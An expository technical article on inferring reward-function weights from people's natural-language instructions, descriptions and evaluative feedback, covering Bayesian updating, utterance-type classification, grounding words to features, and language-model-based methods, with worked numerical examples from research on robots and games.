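# Learning reward weights from instructions, descriptions and feedback in natural language

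## Rewards, features and what an utterance can tell about them

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning and robotics that works out what a person wants from evidence the person supplies, and expresses it in numbers a machine can act on. In its oldest form, inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone acting and searches for goals that would explain those actions. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out early methods for doing this. Engineers usually turn to reward learning because they find it very hard to write the numbers by hand for complex real-world tasks.

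What people say also provides evidence about reward weights. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, describe a household cleaning robot that has to learn where its owner wants it to recharge. An owner who finds it in the living room may say "Great job". One who finds it in the kitchen may tell it that the living room was the right place to go, or complain, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen". All three remarks concern the same preference, but none contains a number. Learning from language means using such remarks to estimate numerical weights and how uncertain those estimates are.

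### Features and weights

A reward function is a rule that gives each action, or each course of behaviour, a number for how good it is to the person. Much of the work on language uses a simple kind. The designer lists some measurable properties of behaviour, called reward features, and attaches to each a reward weight, a number for how much the feature counts and in which direction. The reward of an action *a* is then a weighted sum:

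R(a) = w · φ(a) = w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a) + … + wₖφₖ(a)

Here φ(*a*) is the list of feature values and *w* is the list of weights. A positive weight means the person prefers more of the feature, a negative weight means they prefer less, and a weight of zero means they do not care. The machine can measure the features, but it is not given the weights and tries to infer them.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the formula with mushrooms. A mushroom may be green, spotted, both or neither, and its value to the forager is the sum of the weights for the features it has. The formula also covers longer behaviour if one adds up the features along the way. In one of the robot tasks simulated in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), an arm carries a cup of coffee. The features include the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person and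 how upright the cup stays, each summed over the whole movement. Merker and her co-authors note that engineers may write the features by hand, learn them from data or extract them from a language model given a description of the task.

A linear reward model can represent only preferences that are weighted sums of its features. If its only relevant feature is "quiet", it cannot represent someone who wants quiet at night and does not mind noise by day. Unless the designer adds a feature for quiet at night, the learned weight will be a compromise that is wrong at both times. If a feature is missing, the model has no weight for it and cannot learn that weight from any number of utterances.

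### Bayes' rule

Because the weights are unknown, a careful system keeps a probability for every candidate list of weights. The probabilities it holds before hearing anything form the prior, P(w). The likelihood, P(u | w), is the probability that the person would produce utterance *u* if *w* were their true weights. The posterior, P(w | u), is the set of probabilities after the utterance. Bayes' rule connects them:

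P(w | u) = P(u | w) P(w) / Σ P(u | w′) P(w′)

To update the probability of a reward function, we multiply its prior probability by how likely a person with that reward would have been to say this. We then divide by the sum in the denominator, which runs over all the candidates *w′*, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Most of the difficulty is in the likelihood. The listener wants to infer preferences from words, but the likelihood gives the probability of words given preferences, so the designer has to assume some model of how people with given preferences talk. The rest of the formula is the same for any kind of evidence. Merker and colleagues point out that a likelihood can model demonstrations (behaviour a person performs to show what they want), choices between options, corrections or natural language. A system can therefore combine a sentence and a push on the steering wheel in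 the same calculation, provided it has a likelihood for each.

When a second utterance arrives, the posterior from the first becomes the new prior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, write the update this way for a flight-booking task with five rounds of evidence. If the person's preferences stay fixed, and each piece of evidence depends only on those preferences and the available options, the order of the evidence doesn't matter, because each update just multiplies the prior by a likelihood.

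Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* for keeping a whole distribution rather than a single best guess, which is easier to store but may prove wrong in a later round. They built an assistant that applies Bayes' rule exactly to the choices of simulated travellers, who each pick one of three flights in every round. On new sets of three flights, the assistant predicted the traveller's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2, a small open language model, stayed at 37%, where guessing gives 33%, but reached 76% once they had trained it to imitate the Bayesian assistant. The language models they compared date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how current systems perform without this training. The Bayesian assistant's gain over five rounds does not depend on the age of any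 language model.

The prior also needs care. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a uniform prior when the designer has no opinion, and one concentrated near zero when most things probably do not matter to the person. A strong prior that nobody chose is worse than either. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, report that language models without special training often assumed that everyone wants the cheapest flight. A system that starts with this assumption needs a lot of evidence to learn that a particular traveller doesn't want the cheapest flight.

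### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) starts with the example of a traveller who tells a booking agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. Booking the flight is easier than working out what the traveller likes, because the request fits a preference for JetBlue, for expensive flights, or for both.

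A little algebra makes the problem plain. Give each flight two features, "is JetBlue" and "is expensive", each 1 or 0, and suppose the only alternative is a cheap flight with another airline. The JetBlue flight has features (1, 1) and the alternative (0, 0). If the traveller prefers the first, all that follows is

w(JetBlue) + w(expensive) > 0

The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −0.5) all satisfy this inequality. The last pair describes a traveller who would rather pay less but cares more about the airline. One choice gives one inequality, and a whole region of weights satisfies it.

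The traveller said "the JetBlue flight" when "the expensive flight" would have picked out the same one, which suggests that the airline was the reason for the choice. Lin and colleagues argue that the agent should stay uncertain about price, because the traveller may well prefer cheap flights when all else is equal. They also concede that a speaker may mention an airline merely because it identifies the right flight, so the wording does not prove that the airline mattered.

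Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to three causes. First, if the reward is the same everywhere, every behaviour is optimal, so indifference can never be ruled out. Second, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes no decision. Amin and Singh treat this as a matter of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. Third, as in the JetBlue case, two people with really different preferences can act alike in a given situation. Observing them in another situation, where they would choose differently, can reduce this ambiguity. For example, a choice between a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive one from a rival would distinguish a traveller who likes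 the airline from one who likes high prices.

The same ambiguity arises in driving and robotics. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver who nudges the steering wheel near a construction zone. The driver may want to avoid the cones, change lanes or stay close to some puddles, and the nudge looks the same in each case. Adding "Stay far from the cones!" makes the intention clear. But language can be ambiguous too. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who tells a robot arm "Stay away" when a laptop, a table and a human are all within reach. Only the path the person demonstrates shows which one they meant.

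### This request, and the next one

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the system is for. A booking agent that only has to carry out the present request can find "the JetBlue flight" on the list without knowing why the person wants it. But to learn a preference that will guide later choices, when the list is different and the person may not be there to ask, the agent has to know whether the person wanted that flight for its airline or its price.

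Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalise the distinction in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They prove that for common kinds of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons (a person's choice of the better of two behaviours), several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. They add that this is harmless when all of those functions lead to the same outcome in the intended use. A designer therefore cannot judge whether a reward is known well enough without first specifying which decisions will depend on it.

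Ramachandran and Amir proved that when an agent is uncertain about the reward, the behaviour with the smallest expected loss is the one that is best for the posterior mean. With a linear reward, the agent can therefore average the weights and act on the result. The mean is a sensible basis for one decision, but the agent should still store the full distribution. A mean weight of zero on quiet may come from certainty that the person does not care about it, or from an even split between the person loving it and hating it, and the next utterance should change these two distributions very differently.

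### A courier robot with nine possible rewards

A courier robot carries a parcel across town. Two features describe each route: whether it is quiet and whether it is short. Route A is quiet and long, (1, 0). Route B is noisy and short, (0, 1). Route C is noisy and long, (0, 0). Each feature's weight can be −1, 0 or +1, which gives nine possible reward functions. Before anyone speaks, the robot assigns each one a probability of 1/9.

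| Weight on quiet | Weight on short | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | C |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | B or C |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | B |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | A or C |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | B |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | A |
| +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | A or B |

A customer who will not be home until evening has reason to prefer a longer route, and so to put a weight of −1 on "short". The grid is coarse and has no entry for someone who likes both features but cares twice as much about quiet. Researchers still use grids like this. Hwang and colleagues give each of five features a positive, negative or zero weight, for 242 distinct preferences, and Qiu and colleagues work with 624 possible travellers. Both totals are one less than the full grid (3⁵ = 243 and 5⁴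 = 625), which is consistent with leaving out the person who cares about none of the features, whom the courier's grid includes.

If the robot only sees the customer choose route A, and the customer always picks a best route, five of the nine reward functions are consistent with the choice. Two make A the only best route, and three make it tied for best. How reliably people choose the better option determines how to divide the probability among these five and how much to leave for the other four in case the customer made a mistake.

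For today's delivery, the robot can choose route A, because A is at least as good as any other route under all five remaining sets of weights. Tomorrow, roadworks close A, and the robot must choose between B and C. That choice depends only on the weight on "short", which takes all three possible values across the five sets.

The customer may instead say "Take route A" or "Quiet streets are good." The first is an instruction, an utterance that names an action or goal. It specifies today's route, but the listener must still infer both weights. The second is a description, an utterance about what is good or bad. It gives direct information about the weight on "quiet" but doesn't name a route, and its literal meaning doesn't specify the weight on "short". A customer who likes quiet and short routes equally could say it truthfully and be just as happy with route B.

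To turn either sentence into a posterior, the system first sorts it as an instruction or a description, because the two need different treatment. It then grounds the words, linking "route A" to the option with features (1, 0) and "quiet streets" to the quiet feature. Next, it scores the sentence by assigning it a likelihood under each of the nine reward functions. It should then account for the speaker's reasons, because a customer who names a route when they could have praised quiet streets may have been thinking only of this parcel. After that, it combines the result with other evidence, such as a delivery the customer once rerouted by hand. Finally, it checks the inferred reward against customer choices it has not yet seen, and if the choice between B and C still depends on a weight it does not know, it can ask.

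## Deciding whether an utterance names an action, describes a preference or judges past behaviour

Suppose the courier robot delivered yesterday's parcel by route B, the noisy short one, and the customer comments on it today. "Good job" expresses approval of route B, so it suggests a positive weight on "short". "Quiet streets are good" is just as positive, but it concerns a feature that route B lacks. A program that measured only how positive each remark is would score the two alike and could not tell which weight to raise, so it first has to work out what each remark is about.

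Sumers and colleagues sort utterances into instructions, descriptions and evaluative feedback, which praises or criticises what the learner has just done. They based these types on educational research into how teachers give feedback. The instructions in their work, which they call imperative feedback, always concern an action that the learner should or should not have taken. If a robot has just taken route B, what the sentiment of an utterance applies to depends on its type.

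| Utterance | Type | What the sentiment is about | Target (quiet, short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | Evaluative feedback | The features of route B, just taken | (0, 1) |
| "You should have taken route A" | Instruction | The features of route A | (1, 0) |
| "Quiet streets are good" | Description | The feature mentioned | (1, 0) |

The instruction and the description match here only because quiet is the one feature route A has. If the robot also recorded whether a route was flat, and route A was both quiet and flat, the instruction would point to both features, but the description would still point only to quiet.

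### From sentiment to weights

The last column of the table is the target vector, *f*. Sumers and colleagues fill it in by a rule with three cases:

- f = n(τ), if the utterance judges past behaviour τ
- f = n(G(u)), if the utterance *u* names an action
- f = I(u), if the utterance describes features

Here *n* counts how often each feature occurs in a stretch of behaviour, *G* finds the actions the words refer to, and *I* assigns 1 to every feature mentioned and 0 to the rest. The system then rescales *f* so its entries add up to one, which gives all three types equal weight.

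The other ingredient is the sentiment, ζ, a number for how positive or negative the words are. The researchers obtained it from VADER, a rule-based program that scores text between −1 and 1, and multiplied the result by 30. "Keep it up excellent" came out at +17 and "I think Yellow is bad" at −16. A linear regression connects the sentiment to the weights:

ζ ~ N(f · w, σ²)

This says that the sentiment equals the average weight of the features under discussion, plus random noise with variance σ². It gives Bayes' rule the likelihood it needs without a model of which words the person would choose. If the learner's beliefs about the weights are Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ, an utterance changes them to:

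μ′ = μ + Σf (ζ − f · μ) / (fᵀΣf + σ²)

Σ′ = Σ − Σf fᵀΣ / (fᵀΣf + σ²)

The bracketed term in the first line is the difference between the observed sentiment and the sentiment the learner predicted. The formula divides that difference among the features in the target, with a larger share going to weights whose estimates are more uncertain.

Sumers and colleagues tested this in a game about collecting coloured shapes, and we can use their settings for a calculation by hand. Each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, and σ² is ½. To keep the arithmetic short, we use only three weights, for pink, blue and yellow.

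Suppose the learner collects two pink objects and two blue ones and hears "Good job", scored as +13. The target is (½, ½, 0), so fᵀΣf = 25 × (¼ + ¼) = 12.5. The weights on pink and blue each rise to 12.5 × 13 / (12.5 + 0.5) = 12.5, and yellow stays at 0. The variance of the average of pink and blue falls from 12.5 to about 0.5, but the variance of the difference between them stays at 50, so the learner still cannot tell which colour made the collection good.

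If the teacher instead says "pink is bad", scored at −16, with the same starting beliefs and the same haul, the target is (1, 0, 0). The weight on pink falls to 25 × (−16) / 25.5 ≈ −15.7, with a variance of about 0.5, and the other two weights do not change. If the system had mistaken the sentence for criticism of the whole haul, the weights on pink and blue would both have fallen to about −15.4, and the learner would have started avoiding blue objects even though the teacher had not criticised them.

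The update can also produce implausible weights. When "pink is bad" comes after "Good job", it puts pink at about −15 and blue at about +38, in a game where no object is worth more than 10. Blue gets such a high value because it has to offset pink for the haul to be good on average. That inference is valid if "Good job" measures the value of the haul to within a point or so, but people also praise a decent attempt or an improvement on the last one. A designer who copies this model should probably give praise a larger noise variance than descriptions.

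Sumers and colleagues mention an alternative theory in which teachers respond to the preferences that the learner's behaviour implies, rather than judging the behaviour itself. On that theory, a teacher can say "Good job" after a low-scoring attempt because the learner has finally shown that it understands the value of pink objects.

### How people taught in a collecting game

To study how people teach when they can choose the form, Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people online and paired each teacher with a learner. The learner steered a robot around a level containing 20 objects, five in each corner, and had eight seconds, enough to reach one corner. Every object had a value between −10 and 10 that only the teacher could see. Colour determined whether an object was worth having and shape determined the size of its value, under one of 36 assignments. After each level, the teacher could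 write whatever they liked in a chat window. The 104 pairs played ten levels each, which produced 1,040 messages.

Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. The researchers' own classifier produced these figures, so they include its errors. They add up to more than 100% because a teacher could use several types in the same episode. Teachers began by describing which objects were valuable and moved to praise as the learners improved. Most learners did badly on level 6, and teachers went back to descriptions.

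This order makes sense because a learner can use a description to find out about objects it has never touched, whereas praise can only confirm what it has already collected. A system that understands only praise therefore misses the most important messages at the start, when it has the most to learn.

The 6% figure for instructions is largely due to the game's design. A level offered 124 possible sets of objects, and spelling out the best one is much harder than typing "get the pink squares". Every instruction in the data referred to a corner, as in "Top left would have been better". But teachers could speak only after the level was over, and the next level had a new layout, so the advice about corners no longer applied.

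People use a different mix of utterances when teaching a robot that has only a few nameable actions. Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo (2024), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, asked 12 people to teach a small robot to fetch a cube using six actions: up, down, left, right, pick up and put down. People could speak after every step. Praise and criticism were the most common, followed closely by advice about the next action, while corrections of the last action were much rarer. The mix is different again in conversations with chatbots, where Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that later messages often contain negative feedback and that praise is rare.

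The proportions of instructions, descriptions and evaluations in one task are a poor prior for another. Simulated users can't replace real messages either. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared about a thousand real chatbot conversations with simulated versions of the same tasks, and the simulated users gave far more praise than real ones.

### Three learners

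Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners from this material. The first, the "literal" learner, applies the three-case rule unchanged. It splits each message at punctuation marks and classifies each piece with a logistic regression trained on 685 hand-labelled utterances. The classifier reached a weighted F1 of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1, where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. The learner then uses lists of synonyms to identify mentions of colours, shapes and corners.

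Their pragmatic learner adds two rules of thumb about what people leave unsaid. Teachers often typed only "top left" or "pink circles", which express no sentiment, to mean that these were good, so the first rule replaces a neutral sentiment score with +15. The second rule assumes that people mention what matters, so after every update the learner makes another, with a sentiment of −30, for all the features the speaker did not mention. Both rules are shortcuts for reasoning that formal speaker models carry out explicitly.

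The third learner is a small neural network that is given no information about the three types of utterance. It takes the words of the message, averaged into a list of 30 numbers, and the feature counts of the objects the learner last collected, and it outputs a weight for each of nine kinds of object. The researchers had only 388 suitable training episodes, so they created more by swapping colours and shapes in both the words and the collected objects. The network still learned much of the distinction between the types. It associated "pink" with pink objects regardless of what the learner had just done, but associated praise with the objects last collected.

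The researchers then paired 148 new teachers with these learners. Each score is the percentage of the highest possible total, averaged over the ten levels. For the replayed scores, the researchers fed the learners the earlier messages between humans.

| Learner | With a live teacher | On replayed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 |
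| Human | 44.3 | – |

The learner with the two rules of thumb scored about 8 points higher than the literal learner, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. There was no clear difference between the network and the literal learner. Live teaching improved relative to replayed messages over successive levels, presumably because a live teacher can respond to its particular learner's mistakes.

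The pragmatic learner came within two points of the humans, but the comparison is imperfect. Unlike the models, the humans saw their score after each level, which gave them some direct information about the values. But the humans also had to steer by hand under time pressure, while a model just chose the set of objects it estimated to be worth most.

In a separate test, the researchers drew messages from the whole collection and gave the learners one type at a time. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 from descriptions alone, 50.4 from evaluative feedback and 31.7 from instructions. The literal learner scored 40.6 from descriptions, so most of the benefit of the two rules came from interpreting descriptions better. The network beat the literal learner when the messages came from many teachers, but not when it learned from one person at a time. Sumers and colleagues suspect that individual habits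 of speech made it less accurate. Most real products will also have to learn from one person at a time.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, extended the same division to ten simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and motorway driving. Descriptive feedback generally gave the best results too, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. But the descriptions were numerical scores that a program computed from the true reward for groups of similar situations. The experiment therefore suggests that the information in a description is useful, but it did not test how well a machine can extract that information from a sentence.

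### Sorting with language models

A designer today would replace the synonym lists and the small network with a large language model, and give it the message along with a record of what the machine has just done. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) do this in *From Words To Rewards* for an agent that has to learn a hidden path across a grid. They prompt the model to decide first whether the person is evaluating or correcting, and only then to label squares of the grid as good or bad. Their example of a sentence that needs this step is "to the left of the lamp is good", which could approve of a move the agent has made or suggest one it should make.

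In their experiment with 26 participants, the method beat both a sentiment score and a choice between two paths, provided that people had received guidance on how to phrase their comments. The sentiment score spread a single number over the agent's entire path, which corresponds to only the evaluative case of Sumers and colleagues' three-case rule. The result is therefore stronger evidence against treating every message as praise or blame than against the rule itself.

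Some systems do not classify utterances by type. Abi Nader and colleagues use one language model to identify the features a remark concerns, and a second to estimate how far each weight should move and report a confidence level. Both prompts include the driver's steering correction, so the models can work out what the remark is about without classifying it. A remark therefore need not fit one of the three types, but engineers lose a step they could inspect when the weights come out wrong.

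Measurements of accuracy are harder to find than working systems. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on feedback in real chatbot conversations. It was right 55% of the time when labelling every message in a conversation as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. With six labels, which separated a bare complaint from a complaint that includes a correction, it was right 49% of the time and detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Agreement between human annotators was 0.74 with three labels and 0.60 with six, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

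GPT-5-mini, a newer model, did better on a similar task. Liu, Yun and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 90 conversations, 60 of them simulated, and found an F1 of 0.80 for messages without feedback and 0.78 for explicit praise. The model predicted explicit criticism only 15 times, too few for them to measure its performance on that category properly.

The old classifier's 0.86 looks better than any of the newer figures, but it was tested only on players talking about coloured shapes. The newer figures don't measure the split into praise, instruction and description, and stronger models than these two are now available. A team that depends on the split should label a few hundred of its own users' messages and measure the error rate, as Sumers and colleagues did with their 685.

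### Messages that resist sorting

Some messages contain more than one type. Tarakli and colleagues give the example "That's wrong! You should have gone right. Now try to go up!", which their language model separates into a criticism, a correction and an instruction for the next step. They tested this interpretation on only 20 utterances. Splitting at punctuation would also separate their example, but it fails on a message that Liu, Zhang and Choi quote, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which has no punctuation between the praise and the request. Liu, Zhang and Choi found such mixtures in 5 of the 443 messages they labelled, and gave each a single label by a fixed order of priority. A reward learner can instead split the message by meaning and make one update for each part.

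Splitting an utterance correctly may not be enough. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues object that a single sentiment score cannot represent "the start is good, but the end is bad". Splitting at the comma would separate the two judgements, but the evaluative case would then apply both to the features of the whole trajectory, where they would largely cancel out. The system also has to work out which part of the behaviour each judgement refers to. Other sentences, such as a request for "the JetBlue flight", are instruction and description at once and cannot be split.

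When the type itself is in doubt, as with the lamp, the system can carry the doubt forward instead of picking the likeliest label. If *t* stands for the type, then

P(w | u) = Σ P(t | u) P(w | u, t)

with the sum running over the types. A remark that is 70% likely to be praise and 30% likely to be an instruction produces a blend of the two posteriors in those proportions. The next remark will often show which one was right.

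Any system that scores sentiment separately can misread bare noun phrases. "Pink circles" gets a score of zero, which the regression treats as a measurement. Without a correction, the learner would infer that pink circles are worth nothing, with a variance of about 0.5, when the teacher meant that they are worth collecting. The +15 rule corrects this for teachers who name good things. It would give the wrong result if a teacher used the same two words to answer "What did I do wrong?", so the system also needs the preceding question as input.

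Negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad" caused a different failure. Teachers seldom wrote them, so the small network saw few in training and handled them incorrectly. A current language model should understand such sentences, but the second rule of thumb is still a problem because it lowers the weight of every feature the speaker left out. That is reasonable after "pink squares are good", but after "pink is bad" it also lowers the weights of blue and yellow, even though someone who warns against one colour usually implies that the others are safer. The rule should apply only to positive remarks, or a speaker model should replace it.

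Sarcasm reverses the sentiment of an utterance without changing its words. If the learner has heard "pink is bad", collects only pink and is sarcastically told "Good job", the update moves the weight on pink from −15.7 to about −1.5, erasing nearly everything it learned from the first remark. *The Register Gap* (2026), a study of Nigerian public discourse, reports that on a benchmark called SarcasmBench the 2023 model GPT-4 did worse than smaller models trained for the task, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning could make detection worse. It also notes that a Nigerian speaker may signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English to Pidgin, which the English-only benchmarks do not cover. Newer models may well score higher on these benchmarks, but the scores will not show whether they recognise that switch as sarcasm.

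Praise can also sound sincere without being a judgement of past behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Choi found users praising chatbots to coax them into harmful tasks. Treating such praise as evidence of a good response would reward the wrong behaviour.

The learner can use its current beliefs to catch some misread remarks. Before each remark, the regression predicts a sentiment of f · μ, with variance fᵀΣf + σ². In the sarcastic example, it predicts −15.7, give or take 1, but the remark is scored +13. A gap that large may mean sarcasm, a wrong label or a change of mind, and in all three cases the system does better to ask the person than to average the remark into its estimates.

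## Connecting words to reward features

After classifying a remark such as "stay clear of the cones", a system has to work out which reward weight it refers to. Abi Nader and colleagues used a driving simulator whose reward has up to six weights, which cover keeping to the desired speed, staying centred in the lane, staying on the road, and keeping a safe distance from cones, cars and puddles. Grounding the remark means concluding that the cone weight should go up and the others should stay the same.

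The system must identify which feature the speaker means, whether to raise or lower its weight, and by how much. The direction depends on how the engineer defined the feature. Abi Nader and colleagues' cone feature is 1 when the car is at a safe distance and falls towards 0 as the car gets too close, so avoiding cones takes a positive weight. Hwang and colleagues use positive weights for people who want the robot arm close to an object, so "stay away from the laptop" takes a negative weight. A system that identifies the right feature but uses the wrong sign convention will move towards the object it should avoid.

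Designers have four main ways to make the connection.

| Method | Input | Output | Data needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The words | The features mentioned | Only the list | Misses unlisted phrases |
| Trained encoder | The words and some behaviour | A reward, or a score for how well the two match | Hundreds or thousands of pairs | Learns coincidences in the training data |
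| Language model with a feature list | The words, the feature definitions and the scene | The relevant features, often with weights | No training data, but labelled cases for testing | Marks too many features, or forces a poor match |
| Language model that writes code | The words, the scene and often a demonstration | A new feature or a whole reward function | A few demonstrations, or a simulator | Writes code that runs but measures the wrong thing |

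### Word lists

The collecting-game learners of Sumers and colleagues used lists of synonyms. For the courier robot, "silent" and "peaceful" would raise the weight on quiet, and "noisy" and "loud" would mark what the customer wants to avoid. A list is easy to write and inspect, and it works well when people have only a few things to talk about. But it would miss "keep away from the traffic", which contains none of the listed words, and it would wrongly raise the weight on quiet for "keep it quiet, it's a surprise". An engineer can fix the first error by adding the phrase, but a list of single words can't distinguish a request for secrecy from a request for quiet streets.

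### Encoders trained on language and behaviour

Researchers then tried to learn the connection from examples. MacGlashan and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, trained a system on commands paired with demonstrations. It translated each command into a reward function instead of a fixed sequence of actions, so a robot could carry out the command in a new place by planning again. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, represented the reward as a deep neural network that takes the command as input. Their learned rewards transferred to new tasks and environments, while a network trained to map commands directly to actions did poorly. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, learned the reward and the behaviour together, and generated extra goals during training to help the system handle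 new commands better.

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, built a network called LEARN, which scores whether behaviour matches a command. They cut recorded play of the video game Montezuma's Revenge into 2,708 three-second clips and paid people to write instructions for them, which left 6,870 descriptions after filtering. LEARN takes as input the sentence and the share of time the player spent on each action, such as jumping or moving left, but not the screen image. It outputs the probability that the sentence and the actions are related. For negative examples, the researchers paired the actions with a sentence from elsewhere in the data, or paired the sentence with random action frequencies.

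During play, LEARN gives the agent a bonus at each step:

bonus = γφ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁)

Here *fₜ* is the mix of actions so far, φ is the probability that it is related to the command minus the probability that it is not, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The agent therefore earns a bonus when its actions start to seem more related to the command. Across 15 tasks, agents with the bonus completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents without it. Agents learned faster with the bonus on 11 tasks and slower on one.

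LEARN has no representation of the skull, so it matches "Jump over the skull while going to the left" to a lot of jumping and moving left. Goyal and colleagues think this works anyway because a player can interact with most objects in the game in only one way. But a driver can pass close to a cone or stay well away from it using much the same actions, so the actions alone would provide little information about how to treat cones. LEARN also has a more basic limitation for learning preferences. The researchers chose a form of bonus that leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so it helps an agent reach a goal the designer has already specified. It could not teach the courier robot that a customer prefers quiet streets.

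Trained encoders also pick up coincidences. If every demonstration of "stay close to the table" happens to curve to the left, the network may reward curving left. Hwang and colleagues compared their method with a reward network in the style of Fu and colleagues, which needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Their robot arm's state consists of 19 numbers, and they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which of these mattered for each instruction. Then they added a penalty to the training:

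penalty = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | u) − r(s | u)|

Here *mⱼ* is 1 if the language model marked the *j*th number as relevant and 0 otherwise, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to that number. Training penalizes the network whenever noise in an irrelevant number changes its reward.

With clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. When the instruction left out the object or what to do about it, nearly half of the marked numbers were irrelevant, and the model missed 9% of the relevant ones. Because of these errors, the researchers used a penalty instead of deleting the numbers the model left unmarked. Deleting them led to poor performance, because the network could not recover a number deleted by mistake.

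### Language models that choose from a list

If a language model can judge relevance, a designer can skip the encoder and ask the model about the features directly. Abi Nader and colleagues do this with their two language models, which need no training on driving data. The prompts define the six driving features in plain English. The researchers simulated a driver who wanted to avoid cones and phrased this in six ways. The error in the learned weights, where 0 is perfect, was 0.28 for "Be careful", 0.19 for "Avoid the obstacle" and 0.17 for "Steer clear of the cone", compared with 0.51 for steering corrections alone.

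*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of three models. The first describes what the robot's camera sees, the second turns a person's remark into a written rule, and the third converts the rules that apply into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, speed, distance from objects and distance from people. On 27 scenes with weights set by hand, Mistral Large's average error on distance from people was 0.04, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 0.81, close to having the preference backwards. Gemini's errors on the other three weights were between 0.20 and 0.38, so an average over all four would have hidden the worst one. Newer models may do much better, but a team should still measure the error on each weight separately.

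In the same project, 24 people rated the written rules above 6 out of 7 for how easy they were to interpret, but never saw the robot act on them. The ratings therefore do not show that the robot gave each rule the right weight. A clearly worded rule is still useful because its owner can read and correct it.

Sometimes the words don't mention the feature. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a person asks a robot to throw away a can. In the demonstrations, the robot walks straight past a shirt on the floor but goes around a drill. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of both scenes, told it that the behaviour had changed for a reason the command didn't cover, and asked for possible preferences with a probability for each. If no preference stood out, the system asked the person. After demonstrations with only a drill, the robot also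 avoided a laptop.

The method selects which features a robot should pay attention to when it imitates someone, but does not estimate their weights. In nine simulated scenarios, it tended to do better than using the command alone, though the improvement was statistically significant in only four. Twelve people also tried both stating a preference in their own words and editing a list of features, and they found editing far more effortful and frustrating. It therefore seems better to hide the feature list from users and let the system match their words to features.

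### Language models that add features or write the reward

A language model can also add features to the list. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with a robot whose reward is missing a feature. The robot plans its best path, and a language model compares this path with a person's demonstration, names one feature that would explain the difference and writes code to measure it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning then sets the weights, and the cycle repeats until the robot's path matches the demonstration.

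They compared this with a language model that chose both the features and the weights. On a scale where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst, their method scored 0.90 and the language model 0.63 when the hidden preference concerned a laptop, but the scores were 0.66 and 0.67 when it concerned distance from a person. The language model tended to add many irrelevant features. In the experiments, the program used the true features to decide when to stop. A real system would not have these, so in a home a person would have to judge whether the robot had got it right.

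A system may need to broaden or remove features as well as add them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that responds to spoken-style corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" It first adds a feature for distance from the laptop, then widens it to cover all electronics, and finally switches off features that no longer matter, such as distance from a bowl. FLEX uses language to choose the features and demonstrations to set their weights.

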